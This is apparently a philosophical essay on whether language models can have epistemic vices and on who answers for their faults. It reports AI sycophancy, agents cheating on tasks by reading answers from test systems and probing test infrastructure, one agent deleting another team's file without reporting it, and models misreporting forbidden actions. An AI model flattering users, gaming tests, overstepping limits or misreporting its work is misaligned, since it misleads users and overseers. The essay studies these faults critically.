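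Even with these reservations, "motivated" is informative here in a way that it isn't in the cosine example, because it leads readers to expect the same slant on new questions, including ones where nobody has hinted at an answer. Kunda's definition requires only a preference about the conclusion, and a trained preference of this kind arguably meets it, though it doesn't follow that the model cares how things turn out.

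## Can a model have an epistemic vice, or only produce faulty answers?

Howe and Carroll gave copies of a model a lasting slant by rewarding one kind of answer. That slant is closer to a vice than a single bad answer is, because bluffing once in an exam doesn't make someone a bluffer. But philosophers expect more of a character trait than repetition. The trait must also persist across different situations, help to explain behavior, and belong to someone or something. Language models meet these conditions only in part, and it is hard to say what the trait would belong to.

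### What a trait requires

Cassam defines a character trait as a lasting tendency to behave, think and feel in certain ways. How stable the tendency must be depends on the trait. The philosopher Mark Alfano calls a trait high-fidelity if it requires near-perfect consistency and low-fidelity if it doesn't. Honesty is high-fidelity because someone who tells the truth only when it is convenient isn't honest, whereas occasional cruelty is enough to make someone cruel. Cassam thinks most epistemic character vices are high-fidelity. Meehan points out that Cassam has trouble allowing for low-fidelity ones as well, because Cassam also says that a vice must obstruct knowledge systematically.

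Cassam gives the example, which Meehan retells, of the Birmingham Six, who were convicted of a 1974 pub bombing and said that the police had beaten confessions out of them. Judges refused to believe them, since that would have meant admitting that the police were at fault, and the men weren't released until 1991. Yet Lord Denning, one of the judges, had made open-minded rulings in other cases, for instance on the property rights of unmarried couples. Cassam concludes, in line with Battaly's distinction between acts and dispositions, that Denning's thinking about the Six was closed-minded but that Denning himself may not have been.

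A trait should also explain something. In *Vice Epistemology*, Cassam (2016) imagines Oliver, who believes that government agents blew up the World Trade Center. Oliver can give reasons, such as an article on a conspiracy website, but it takes his gullibility and his cynicism about official sources to explain why such poor reasons convince him. This explanation would be empty if the belief were the only sign of his gullibility. It becomes informative when the trait predicts other beliefs, and Cassam cites research by the psychologist Viren Swami and colleagues in which the best predictor of belief in one conspiracy theory was belief in others.

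In other ways, Cassam's requirements for a trait are weaker than those of many philosophers. He doesn't think people must have worked to acquire it, or that it must be deep enough to mention in an obituary. Oliver may be gullible about some subjects and not others. This makes it easier for a model to have a trait, because many of its faults appear only with certain kinds of question.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

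Sycophancy is a good test case because OpenAI has described in detail how it produced a sycophantic model. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model had become much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

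OpenAI traces the problem to training, which used several reward signals to score such things as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and some other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the pull towards flattery existed before the update, which only removed part of what had been opposing it.

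OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch this. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, though user approval is a poor way to detect flattery. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it.

Calling a model "sycophantic" helps explain its behavior. Praising a poem and encouraging someone to quit their job on impulse look like different faults, but a single disposition to please would account for both. OpenAI's explanation in terms of reward signals is more fundamental, but it doesn't make the trait word redundant, just as a neuroscientific explanation of arrogance wouldn't show that nobody is arrogant. Crerar discusses a similar choice between explaining a doctor's wrong diagnosis by a bias built into all human brains and explaining it by that doctor's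 arrogance. Only the second explanation is about this doctor in particular. Developers can use facts about reward signals to decide what to change, and users can use the trait word to predict how a model will behave in their next conversation.

Sycophancy extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, which helps explain why training on approval produces them. Companies have since replaced many of those models, so the figure shouldn't be taken as the rate for models in late 2026.

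Agreement is not always a fault, since some users are right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between "social alignment and epistemic integrity". After the withdrawal, OpenAI similarly wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Researchers therefore have to compare a count of agreeable answers with some standard of how much agreement is warranted. Cheng and colleagues used other people's judgments as the standard, which is reasonable, though people can be too harsh on strangers.

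### Network, character or product

One candidate for what was sycophantic in April 2025 is the trained network, the billions of numbers that OpenAI had adjusted. But OpenAI did not change those numbers in its first remedy. Late on the Sunday night, before restoring the earlier version, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly.

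If new instructions make a network less sycophantic, that doesn't show it never had the trait. It may still be disposed to flatter even though the instructions keep it from doing so, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. To find out, researchers would have to test the network under many different instructions, since a network disposed to flatter should do so whenever nothing in the prompt opposes it.

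The vice might instead belong to the assistant, understood as a character whose lines the network writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, guessed which sport the unknown Michael Batkin played when continuing a text, but declined when answering as the assistant. Perhaps "ChatGPT is sycophantic" is true in the way "Uriah Heep is a sycophant" is. Readers of *David Copperfield* can describe Heep's vices accurately and in detail without supposing that he exists. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* refers to the model's "default personality" and says the company is building ways for users to choose between several. If a fault disappears when the user chooses a different personality, it seems to be a fault of the character.

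The comparison with fiction is limited because an assistant, unlike Heep, flatters real people, who may act on what they read. Dickens also decided what Heep is like, whereas OpenAI was surprised by its assistant and had to investigate it.

The remaining candidate is the whole product, including its instructions, search tools and memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, which a test of the network alone would have missed. The product is also all that most users see. But products can change quickly while keeping the same name. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, so a warning about "GPT-4o" in April might have been out of date by May.

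There may be no single right answer, because people use trait words for different purposes. Users want to know what the product will do, while another company building on the same network with its own instructions wants to know about the network. Critics should say whether they mean the product or the network, because "GPT-4o is sycophantic" can't be tested until someone specifies the version and the instructions.

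### Traits and situations

Some philosophers doubt that even people have character traits as we usually understand them. Situationists argue that circumstances explain behaviour much better than character does. Cassam quotes Gilbert Harman's remark that there is "no reason at all to believe in character traits as ordinarily conceived". He also quotes Alfano, who argues from psychological experiments that many people aren't generally curious or flexible, but reason that way after receiving sweets, succeeding at anagrams or watching a comedy. A defender of traits can appeal to narrower ones, such as being curious while in a good mood, but then has to show that these explain anything.

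Language models are easier to test for epistemic vices than people are. An experimenter can put twenty models in exactly the same situation, then change one detail and repeat the test without the models remembering the previous attempt. The largest recent body of evidence concerns cheating at tasks rather than sycophancy. Cheating is partly an epistemic fault, because an agent that presents a faked result as finished work misleads its user about what it has done.

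Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with repeated runs. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Every model faced the same scenarios, so something about the models must explain the gap.

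That doesn't yet show that cheating is a stable trait of Gemini 3.8 Flash, because the score is an average. A model could score 50% by cheating in half its runs of every scenario, which would suggest a general tendency, or by always cheating in half the scenarios and never in the rest, which would suggest a reaction to particular situations. A low average doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the trait. A student who cheated in one exam out of 25 would still be a cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1% is about the same, though Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible.

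The headline of Cawley (2026) in TechRadar, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, treats cheating as a trait in the full sense, one that carries over from small matters to serious ones. There is some support for this. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. As in Swami's finding about conspiracy theories, one fault predicted others. But those models had learned to cheat, and another model may cheat on a low-stakes task for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, such as unclear rules.

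Instructions also make a large difference. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking challenges under three prompts. With no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of the models' successes involved it, usually because a model had looked up the solution or read the answer from the testing system. When the prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more in response to an instruction. The models also moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A situationist can cite the drop in cheating as evidence, but someone who believes in traits can reply that the change of method suggests some models still tended to get the answer by whatever route remained open.

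In his reply to Alfano, Cassam accepts that virtues such as curiosity may be rare, but finds it hard to believe that gullibility and closed-mindedness are rare too, or that they vary with the weather. Kouremetis's results similarly count more against the claim that the models are honest than against the claim that they have a vice. Honesty is a high-fidelity trait, and all but one of the models cheated when the prompt didn't mention cheating. If a tendency to cheat is low-fidelity, as cruelty is, a model can have it and still do much of its work honestly. Even under the strictest prompt, eight models passed some challenges by cheating.

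### Obstruction without motives

If a product is sycophantic in a stable way, its sycophancy might count as a vice on Cassam's obstructive account. In *Vice Epistemology*, the test is whether a trait impedes effective and responsible inquiry, meaning inquiry that tends to produce knowledge and follows the evidence with due care. This test does not require a motive, and a sycophantic chatbot clearly impedes the inquiries of people who consult it.

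A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user may obstruct knowledge even when the chatbot says nothing false. An expert might be nearly always right and use a chatbot that always agrees with her. Julia Driver, whose account resembles Cassam's, counts a trait as an intellectual vice if it produces mostly false beliefs, but here the chatbot's agreement would mostly support true ones. Because the chatbot would agree whether or not she was right, its agreement gives her no additional reason for her belief. If she treats it as confirmation, she will be too confident, and the chatbot won't correct her when she is wrong. Cassam's account handles this case better because it is concerned with knowledge and not just with the number of true beliefs.

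A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees also impedes inquiry consistently, but nobody would say it has a vice. Crerar raises this kind of difficulty for both Driver and Cassam by asking why bad eyesight isn't a vice on their accounts. Driver replies that only character traits can be vices, and she later widens this to qualities of the mind. Crerar finds the restriction arbitrary, because if bad effects are what make something a vice, it is unclear why their source should matter. The wider version also seems to count poor memory and weakness at arithmetic as vices.

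A better reply is that the thermometer has no correct reading to give, whereas a sycophantic model often has a better answer available. GPT-5 and Grok 4 made fewer errors relative to their correct answers when Kalai and colleagues told them that guessing would be penalized, and the models in Kouremetis's experiment cheated much less when told not to. Explaining that the stakes are high does not improve anyone's eyesight, because poor eyesight is an incapacity. A vice is more like a failure to use an ability that one has.

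This reply excludes the thermometer but not every machine. A navigation app that directs drivers past its sponsors' petrol stations could also have given them a better route, and we would blame the company without thinking that the app had a bad character. Cassam's requirement that a vice reflect badly on whoever has it would exclude the app, and probably the chatbot too. Crerar concludes that such accounts identify a real kind of badness, but one closer to unreliability than to bad character, and this seems right for models too. *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers* (Van Eyghen, 2025) takes a similarly functional view of virtue, on which AI could surpass people in accuracy and fairness, though probably not in creativity or intellectual autonomy.

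*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models aren't epistemic agents at all, because they have "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". On this view, a model can't be untrustworthy in the way a person can, and the problem is that people accept fluent text in place of a real evaluation of the evidence. This is a real danger to users, but the claim about models' internal workings is too strong, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that partly determines whether it has enough information to answer.

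Obstructing knowledge may be the wrong test of epistemic vice, even for people. Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, describes people who grew up with domineering know-it-alls and are so anxious not to resemble them that they give up their beliefs too easily. This systematically obstructs their knowledge, but Dolin thinks they deserve no blame because they have overcorrected on the way to real humility. A chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects behaves similarly. If its developers were trying to make it less overconfident, "sycophantic" might be a harsh word for the result. Dolin uses such cases to argue that vices involve bad motives, the feature of human vice that models are least likely to share.

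### The missing motive

Human sycophants want something, such as promotion or affection. OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks as a signal to adjust GPT-4o during training, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4o wanted the clicks. A model can have a disposition that earned reward in training without pursuing reward when someone uses it.

Howe and Carroll's copies of Llama had a preference in a thin sense, and a sycophantic model might have the same kind of preference for agreement. This still wouldn't satisfy Tanesini, who requires a motive to avoid or oppose something epistemically good, such as the truth or the effort of finding it. A system that favours agreement isn't avoiding the truth, since it will state the truth whenever the user already believes it.

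Asking models about their motives doesn't help much. After models tried to cheat on its tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, asked them whether they had done anything forbidden. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted the action, they often described it as allowed, and AISI says they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. If a model misunderstood the rules, it made a mistake, and a person who did the same would have an excuse. We can't determine how often this happened from the cheating rate or from the model's later account.

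In *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, a talk to the Australasian Association of Philosophy, Declan Humphreys (2025) proposes applying vice epistemology to sycophantic models without treating them as agents. Training combines the preferences of many people, and Humphreys asks whether this can produce a collective epistemic vice that the model carries even though it has no agency.

This has the advantage of starting from real motives, since the people who click the buttons do have wishes. But it isn't clear that they form the right kind of collective. Meehan, drawing on work by Margaret Gilbert and Miranda Fricker, explains an institution's vices through its members' joint commitments and shared ethos. ChatGPT's users are strangers who have made no joint commitment. Each may have only a slight, forgivable liking for encouragement, but training can turn many slight preferences into a strong tendency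 that none of the users has. If we call that tendency a vice, we are again judging it by its effects.

Another approach is to define a moral-sounding term so that it needs no motive. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, describes sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and scheming as forms of "epistemic betrayal", characterised by how models function and how reliable they are rather than by mental states or moral intent. A technical definition can exclude motive, but readers will still associate betrayal with a disloyal friend. A word such as "unreliability" would cover the same behaviour without suggesting disloyalty.

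### Virtue as a training target

AI companies also use this vocabulary to decide what to build. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks for honesty and warns against biased reasoning and "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy. OpenAI includes honesty among the principles in its Model Spec, which describes how models should behave, and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

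Describing a trait in a document doesn't give a model that trait. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update, and OpenAI later conceded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), which argues that AI agents should behave as an ideally virtuous human inquirer would, says that the honesty and truthfulness of leading models remain "somewhat limited and brittle". If having the trait of honesty requires near-perfect consistency, a model whose honesty is brittle hardly has it.

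But suppose the training succeeds, and a model reliably tells users when they are wrong. It would be odd not to call it honest just because it was trained, since parents and teachers train children too. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues of character through practice and habit. But as Crerar explains, he also distinguished full virtue from the "natural virtue" of children and animals, who lack the practical wisdom to choose the right means to good ends. A model that contradicted every user would lack that wisdom, as would one that always agreed. To have the full virtue of honesty, a model would have to judge when a blunt correction is needed and when encouragement is harmless. Researchers can at least partly test that judgment by varying the case and checking whether the answers change appropriately.

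Developers can measure whether a model's answers to controversial questions are vaguer than the evidence justifies, but they can't test everything that calling the model cowardly implies, because cowards are afraid and are vague on purpose. Reducing unjustified vagueness is worthwhile whether or not anything in the model resembles fear. Humility raises the same problem. *The Polite Liar* describes it as recognising one's limitations and asserting modestly, and recommends training models to express calibrated uncertainty, cite sources and decline to answer when they lack evidence. But calibration alone doesn't establish humility, since nobody calls a perfectly calibrated weather forecast humble.

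Training can make a trait word accurately describe what a model reliably does without making it accurately describe what the model cares about. The same standard has to apply to praise and criticism. A company that calls its model honest because of how it behaves can't object that "sycophantic" presupposes a mind. OpenAI didn't make this objection in 2025, and even called GPT-4o's responses "disingenuous", a word people normally use for someone who knows better.

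## Who is responsible when a model's answer shows a vice?

OpenAI called GPT-4o's answers "disingenuous", but OpenAI itself withdrew the update and explained what had gone wrong. Nobody expected GPT-4o to do either. Even an accurate vice label doesn't settle who is responsible, because the duty to answer for a model's fault can fall on a company.

"Responsible" can mean several things. Someone is causally responsible for a falsehood if they helped to bring it about. A fault is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's own character. An agent is accountable for a fault if others can hold the agent to answer or pay for it. (The philosopher Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996.)

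In everyday life, someone can cause harm, be liable for it, or have a vice without deserving blame. A driver who has a seizure without any warning may cause a crash, but the crash isn't evidence of bad character and nobody should blame him. A delivery firm may have to pay for a careless driver's accident even if it chose and trained him well. Battaly's indoctrinated member of the Hitler Youth has a vice of his own, though on her account he doesn't deserve blame for it.

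### What each party can answer for

A language model can cause a falsehood. The falsehood may also be attributable to the model in a thin sense, if it comes from a stable disposition rather than an accident of one conversation. But if having a character requires motives or values, the falsehood isn't attributable to the model.

Models fall short most clearly on accountability. In *Cut the bullshit*, a paper on AI tutors in universities, Flenady and Sparrow (2025) point out that it makes no sense to jail a military drone for wrongly killing civilians. Similarly, a chatbot has no money to compensate anyone, and as far as we know it loses nothing it values when its developer retrains or withdraws it. It also can't reliably explain its errors. Claude, for instance, described using the schoolbook method for a sum it had worked out another way.

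Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in their 2024 article that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth. They expressly set aside whether it is morally responsible for what it says, so anyone who reads "ChatGPT is a bullshitter" as a claim about blame is adding something to their argument.

Developers and deployers can be responsible in all of these ways. They employ people who make decisions and can give reasons for them, and they have money and the power to change the product. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. When the two are separate companies, the developer controls the training, and the deployer usually decides which instructions the model receives, which documents it can consult and who may use it.

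Users can also be responsible in all these ways, but their position varies much more. A student who hands in an invented reference misleads the marker, whereas a patient who believes a chatbot's medical advice is misled. Both contributed to the outcome by asking the question, but that is very little evidence of blame.

### Does "bullshitter" blame the machine?

The technology journalist Benj Edwards, in *Why AI chatbots are the ultimate BS machines* (2023), warned that companies might use "hallucinations" as an excuse to blame the model for faulty outputs instead of taking responsibility. Hicks and colleagues shared this worry and repeated it in *Scientific American*. They wrote that crediting programs with agency may shift blame away from programmers and users, which would be especially serious in health care.

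OpenAI recognises that "hallucination" makes its models sound human but still uses the word. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that it does so because the word hides a weakness of the product in a competitive market. Engineers were already using the word in the 1980s, long before companies sold chatbots, but a company can still find an old word convenient. Edwards preferred "confabulation", but that word also makes the fault sound innocent and leaves out the company.

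"Bullshit" faces a similar objection. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website for researchers, calls it a category mistake to attribute indifference to something that can't care. It warns that treating AI systems as human leads to "inappropriate blame, and confusion about responsibility". But the post departs from its own advice when it accuses systems that imitate scientific authority of "synthetic epistemic fraud, even in the absence of intention", since fraud requires an intention at least as clearly as bullshit does.

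Pantsar and Fabry also object that Hicks and colleagues set out to describe ChatGPT's output but, in arguing for hard bullshit, ended up discussing what its developers intended. This criticism is fair if the aim is to explain why a chatbot makes mistakes, but we need to discuss the developers to decide who should answer for those mistakes.

Those who prefer "hallucinate" and those who prefer "bullshit" are both right to criticize the other's word, mainly because of how the sentences are built. "The model hallucinated a court case" and "the model bullshitted about a court case" both make the model the subject and leave out the company that sold a legal research tool without connecting it to a database of real cases. "Bullshit machine", the phrase Hicks and colleagues recommend in Scientific American, is somewhat better than "bullshitter" because it implies that someone made the machine. Experiments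 could test whether such differences in wording affect whom people blame.

In a 2026 comment, Vidotto proposes looking for the mechanism that distorted the answer instead of inferring intent. His audit separates factual errors, systematic omissions, bias in the training text, and distortions caused by later training or by the prompt. He hopes this will make responsibility clearer, and it probably would, because it could trace one-sided training text to the developer that chose it, or an omitted defect to the shop that instructed the model not to mention defects. The audit would not settle how much care each company should have taken.

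### Where the indifference might lie

If a chatbot's answer is bullshit but the chatbot isn't to blame, perhaps someone else is indifferent to the truth. In Undark, Bergstrom and Ogbunu pointed to the designers, and Liberman's phrase "bullshit by proxy" on Language Log suggests a similar view.

The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), a column in a college newspaper, presents the objection that designers do care about accuracy, since models that weren't reliably right wouldn't be useful and couldn't support a multi-trillion-dollar industry. The column argues from the way models learn that this objection is subtly mistaken. But the objection is at least partly right, because companies do reward models for correct answers. They may still care only that a product is accurate enough to sell, and could therefore neglect the questions that few customers ask.

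The designers' intentions also matter less than they may seem to. Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that OpenAI's developers meant to deceive anyone about what ChatGPT is for. If they are right, we shouldn't call the developers hard bullshitters, but we can still blame them if they were careless. It is easier to find out what a company knew, and what it did about it, than whether its engineers cared about the truth.

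*The Polite Liar*, by Bentley DeVilling, attributes a model's indifference to truth to its reward scheme. DeVilling holds that any system whose rewards don't depend on truth is already bullshitting, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". In one example from 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model had no access to a clock but said it was 3:47 in the afternoon, and apologised only when the user questioned this.

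On this account, improving a model's internal sense of its own accuracy wouldn't be enough. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If it states every answer flatly, a user who trusts it will still be wrong 30% of the time, without any warning. DeVilling therefore wants developers to train raters to penalise unjustified assertions.

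The reward scheme is a good place to look for the cause of a vice, because developers can change it. But a reward scheme can't be held responsible. DeVilling calls bullshit "a mode of production, not a moral flaw" and says that RLHF "codifies indifference as policy". The first remark may be right about the model, but people adopt policies, and a developer who knows what its rewards encourage and keeps them anyway is open to moral criticism.

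Hicks and colleagues suggest that the user may be the bullshitter, for example when a student hands in a generated essay. They argue that a student who cared about the truth wouldn't use a program notorious for making up sources. This describes some students well, but not a lawyer who relies on invented cases because he thinks they are real. He is careless, but he surely cares whether the cases exist, since his opponents will look them up.

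Users can also check only what they are competent to judge. Some universities expect students to take responsibility for the accuracy of their AI tutor's answers. Flenady and Sparrow call this perverse, because students have to vouch for claims they haven't yet learned to assess. It also reverses the normal arrangement, in which teachers are responsible to their students for what they teach. The argument is strongest for beginners, since an expert who could have checked an answer in a minute has much less excuse for not doing so.

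Models may also pick up their faults from people in general. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation in which Google's Gemini wrote a story about a male surgeon. When the user asked why the surgeon was a man, Gemini called it "a subconscious bias on my part". The assumption that surgeons are men presumably came from many human writers, and much of chatbots' confident guessing may come from them too.

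Tracing a model's vice to the human writing it learned from may explain where the fault began, but it divides responsibility among so many people that nobody has to do anything about it. Publishers who print a popular myth are responsible for printing it, even if most people believe it. Developers are likewise responsible for a model's faults, because they choose which human habits to train on and which to correct afterwards.

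### The company's own vices

Perhaps the vice belongs to a company as a whole, even if none of its employees has it. Meyer (2023), in *The epistemic vices of corporations*, looked for such vices in employees' reviews of their employers on the website Glassdoor. He picked out 71 adjectives that relate to knowledge and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which of them tend to go together. This gave him six vices: incompetence, dishonesty, unreliability, fragmentation, ambiguity and complexity. Psychologists identified the "big five" human personality traits in a similar way. Meyer thinks only a collective can have the vices of ambiguity and complexity.

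A company may have a vice because most of its members do, or because its structure and culture lead decent people to behave badly together. Meyer thinks a company can be epistemically vicious without a bad motive, either because its systems for recording and sharing information work badly or because it has no commitment to good epistemic aims. Other philosophers set stricter conditions. Miranda Fricker, for example, thinks a collective has a vice of character only if its members are jointly committed to a bad motive.

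Meyer's account makes it easier to attribute vices to AI companies than to their models, because a company has members with aims and can adopt or fail to adopt commitments. However, employee reviews show how a company looks from inside, and a resentful former employee may call even an honest employer dishonest. The reviews also don't show whether a particular chatbot's faults come from the company's vices, since careful companies sometimes release faulty products.

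OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts, which shows what better evidence of a company's vice might look like. The weakness was in how OpenAI used what its own people had noticed, not in anyone's indifference to the truth. But one bad decision doesn't establish a vice, just as one closed-minded ruling didn't in Lord Denning's case. A critic would need to show that OpenAI repeatedly discounted such warnings.

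### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control it and can know what it will do. But the makers of a learning machine may be unable to predict its behaviour, because that depends on what it has picked up from data. It then seems unfair to blame the makers and pointless to blame the machine. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

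Flenady and Sparrow extend the argument from harmful acts to false statements. When people tell us something, they commit to giving reasons for it if we ask. Human bullshitters ignore this commitment, but we can still confront them with it. A chatbot can't make such a commitment, so there is a "testimony gap" when people take its output as a report about the world. Flenady and Sparrow compare this with a worry in Plato's *Phaedrus* that a written text can't defend itself and needs its "father", the author, to come to its aid. Universities deal with the problem by naming authors who can answer criticism, but generated text has no author to name.

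But plenty of useful text has no named author. Few people know who compiled a railway timetable or wrote a medicine label, and they don't need to, because the railway and the manufacturer take responsibility for the text. A company could take responsibility for its chatbot's answers in the same way. If it instead tells users to check everything themselves, the testimony gap results partly from that decision.

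Matthias's argument is also weaker if the kind of fault is foreseeable. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would invent a story about John Major and a pond, but anyone who had tested the system knew that it invented stories. Kalai and colleagues can estimate how often a model that has only been pretrained will get birthdays wrong, though they can't say whose. Knowing that a kind of error will occur is enough to require precautions. A restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight is to blame when a customer falls ill, even if it couldn't have predicted which one.

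For a company to be responsible, precautions also have to be available. Fisher (2024) describes guardrails as one example in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, and a company that leaves them out can be held responsible for that choice. Pantsar and Fabry think that some factual mistakes are inevitable, given how these systems work, and that users should therefore share the job of dealing with them. This is reasonable, but a particular mistake may still have been avoidable, and a company that knows its product will sometimes be wrong is less able to claim that it didn't expect mistakes.

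The reply doesn't close the gap completely, because models sometimes fail in ways that nobody has seen before, and then there may be no one to blame. Even so, someone can still have a duty to put things right for the victim, as the delivery firm does after its driver's accident.

A more common difficulty is that too many people are involved. The people who chose the training text, wrote the raters' instructions, approved the release and bought the product may each have made a small mistake while expecting someone else to catch it, so that each can truthfully say the fault wasn't mainly theirs. Companies can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand who must check what.

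### When a chatbot says sorry

Chatbots often talk as if they were accountable. In 2025, ChatGPT gave Richard Murphy, who writes the blog Tax Research UK, a list of articles from his own blog that didn't exist. According to Naked Capitalism's *Richard Murphy Gets ChatGPT to Describe How It Inherently Makes Shit Up* (2025), it then wrote "I take responsibility for the confusion it caused" and promised to verify every reference in future. Yet the lesson for readers was that anyone who wants references from ChatGPT should specify that the sources must exist, which left the user to prevent the next error.

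Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots' apologies are empty. They compare these apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's description of a full, or "categorical", apology, which has twelve features. For example, the person apologising accepts blame, regrets the wrong unconditionally, feels appropriate emotions such as guilt, and commits to reform and redress. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold has almost none of these features. A chatbot's apology is wordier and fits the occasion better, but Magnus and colleagues think it does no better on the features that matter morally.

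In one example, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it had given earlier had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted to "help make things right", although nothing in the conversation showed that it had given such an answer. It offered to look into the topic again but couldn't repay the $130, which Microsoft could have done.

Smith's list describes an ideal, so falling short of it shows only that chatbots can't make the weightiest kind of apology. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't genuinely apologise at all. An apology is a performative act, like an umpire's call, and saying the words achieves nothing unless the speaker has the right standing. It is also meant to repair a relationship between people who recognise each other as moral agents and can commit to behaving differently. A chatbot tends to apologise whenever someone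 complains, whether or not it made a mistake, and we wouldn't think a person who did this was sincere.

Magnus and colleagues accept that it may be useful to pretend that a chatbot is making assertions when it states facts. A friend can direct us to a part of the sky by mentioning Orion's belt, and we can follow the directions without believing in a giant hunter. Similarly, we can treat a chatbot's sentence as an assertion and then ask whether it is true. But if we pretend that its apology is real, we learn nothing about the world, only about an imaginary remorseful speaker. An apology would carry some information if chatbots apologised more strongly for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when they had made none.

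Magnus and colleagues also note that many chatbots forget a conversation once the user closes it, which makes a promise to do better worthless. Memory features weaken this point. A chatbot that remembered Murphy's complaint and checked his references from then on would, in practice, have kept its promise. It still wouldn't have shown a change of heart, but most users would care more about getting correct references.

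"Bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense doesn't quite fit these apologies, because an apology is neither true nor false. Magnus and colleagues suggest we could stretch the term to cover indifference to the moral record, meaning who wronged whom and how. Copilot's apology would then qualify, because Copilot accepted the user's account of an earlier conversation without evidence.

When ChatGPT writes "I take responsibility", the user may think that someone has accepted responsibility, but OpenAI hasn't agreed to anything. It would be more honest for a company to have its chatbot state that the answer was wrong, name the company and explain how to complain.

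### An invented dose

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a chatbot built on another company's model. A junior doctor asks it for the dose of an antibiotic for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The hospital's formulary, its official list of drugs and doses, gives 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 180 milligrams for this child, but the hospital hasn't connected the chatbot to it. The chatbot answers that hospital guidelines recommend 40 milligrams per kilogram, though no such guideline exists. The doctor gives 480 milligrams, and the child becomes seriously ill but recovers.

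All four parties helped to cause this. They differ in what they knew, what they could have prevented and what they can now repair:

| Party | Knew beforehand | Could have prevented it by | Can repair it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing in the ordinary sense, though there may have been some internal sign of doubt | Declining to answer, if its training and instructions had favoured this | Nothing on its own |
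| Developer | Its models sometimes invent figures | Rewarding guesses less, testing questions about doses, telling the hospital the results | Retraining the model, warning other hospitals, contributing to compensation |
| Hospital | Its staff would ask about doses, and the right doses were in its formulary | Connecting the formulary, blocking such questions or requiring a second check | Treating the child, telling the parents the truth, paying compensation, changing the system |
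| Doctor | The child's weight and, if the hospital had explained it, the risk of invented answers | Looking up the dose | Reporting the error quickly and helping with treatment |

Suppose staff ask 200 questions a day about doses, and the model invents a dose in one of every 1,000 test answers. The hospital should then expect about one invented dose every five days, or 73 a year. Even if doctors catch nine out of ten, about seven a year will reach patients. No one could have predicted this particular answer, but a hospital that has these figures can't claim that the accident fell into a responsibility gap. If it never asked for them, it needs a good explanation.

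On these facts, the hospital seems to bear most of the blame. It had the correct dose in its records and chose to give tired staff a chatbot that had no access to those records. The developer would deserve at least as much blame as the hospital if it had advertised the model as safe for prescribing, but much less if it had warned the hospital never to use the model for doses without a formulary.

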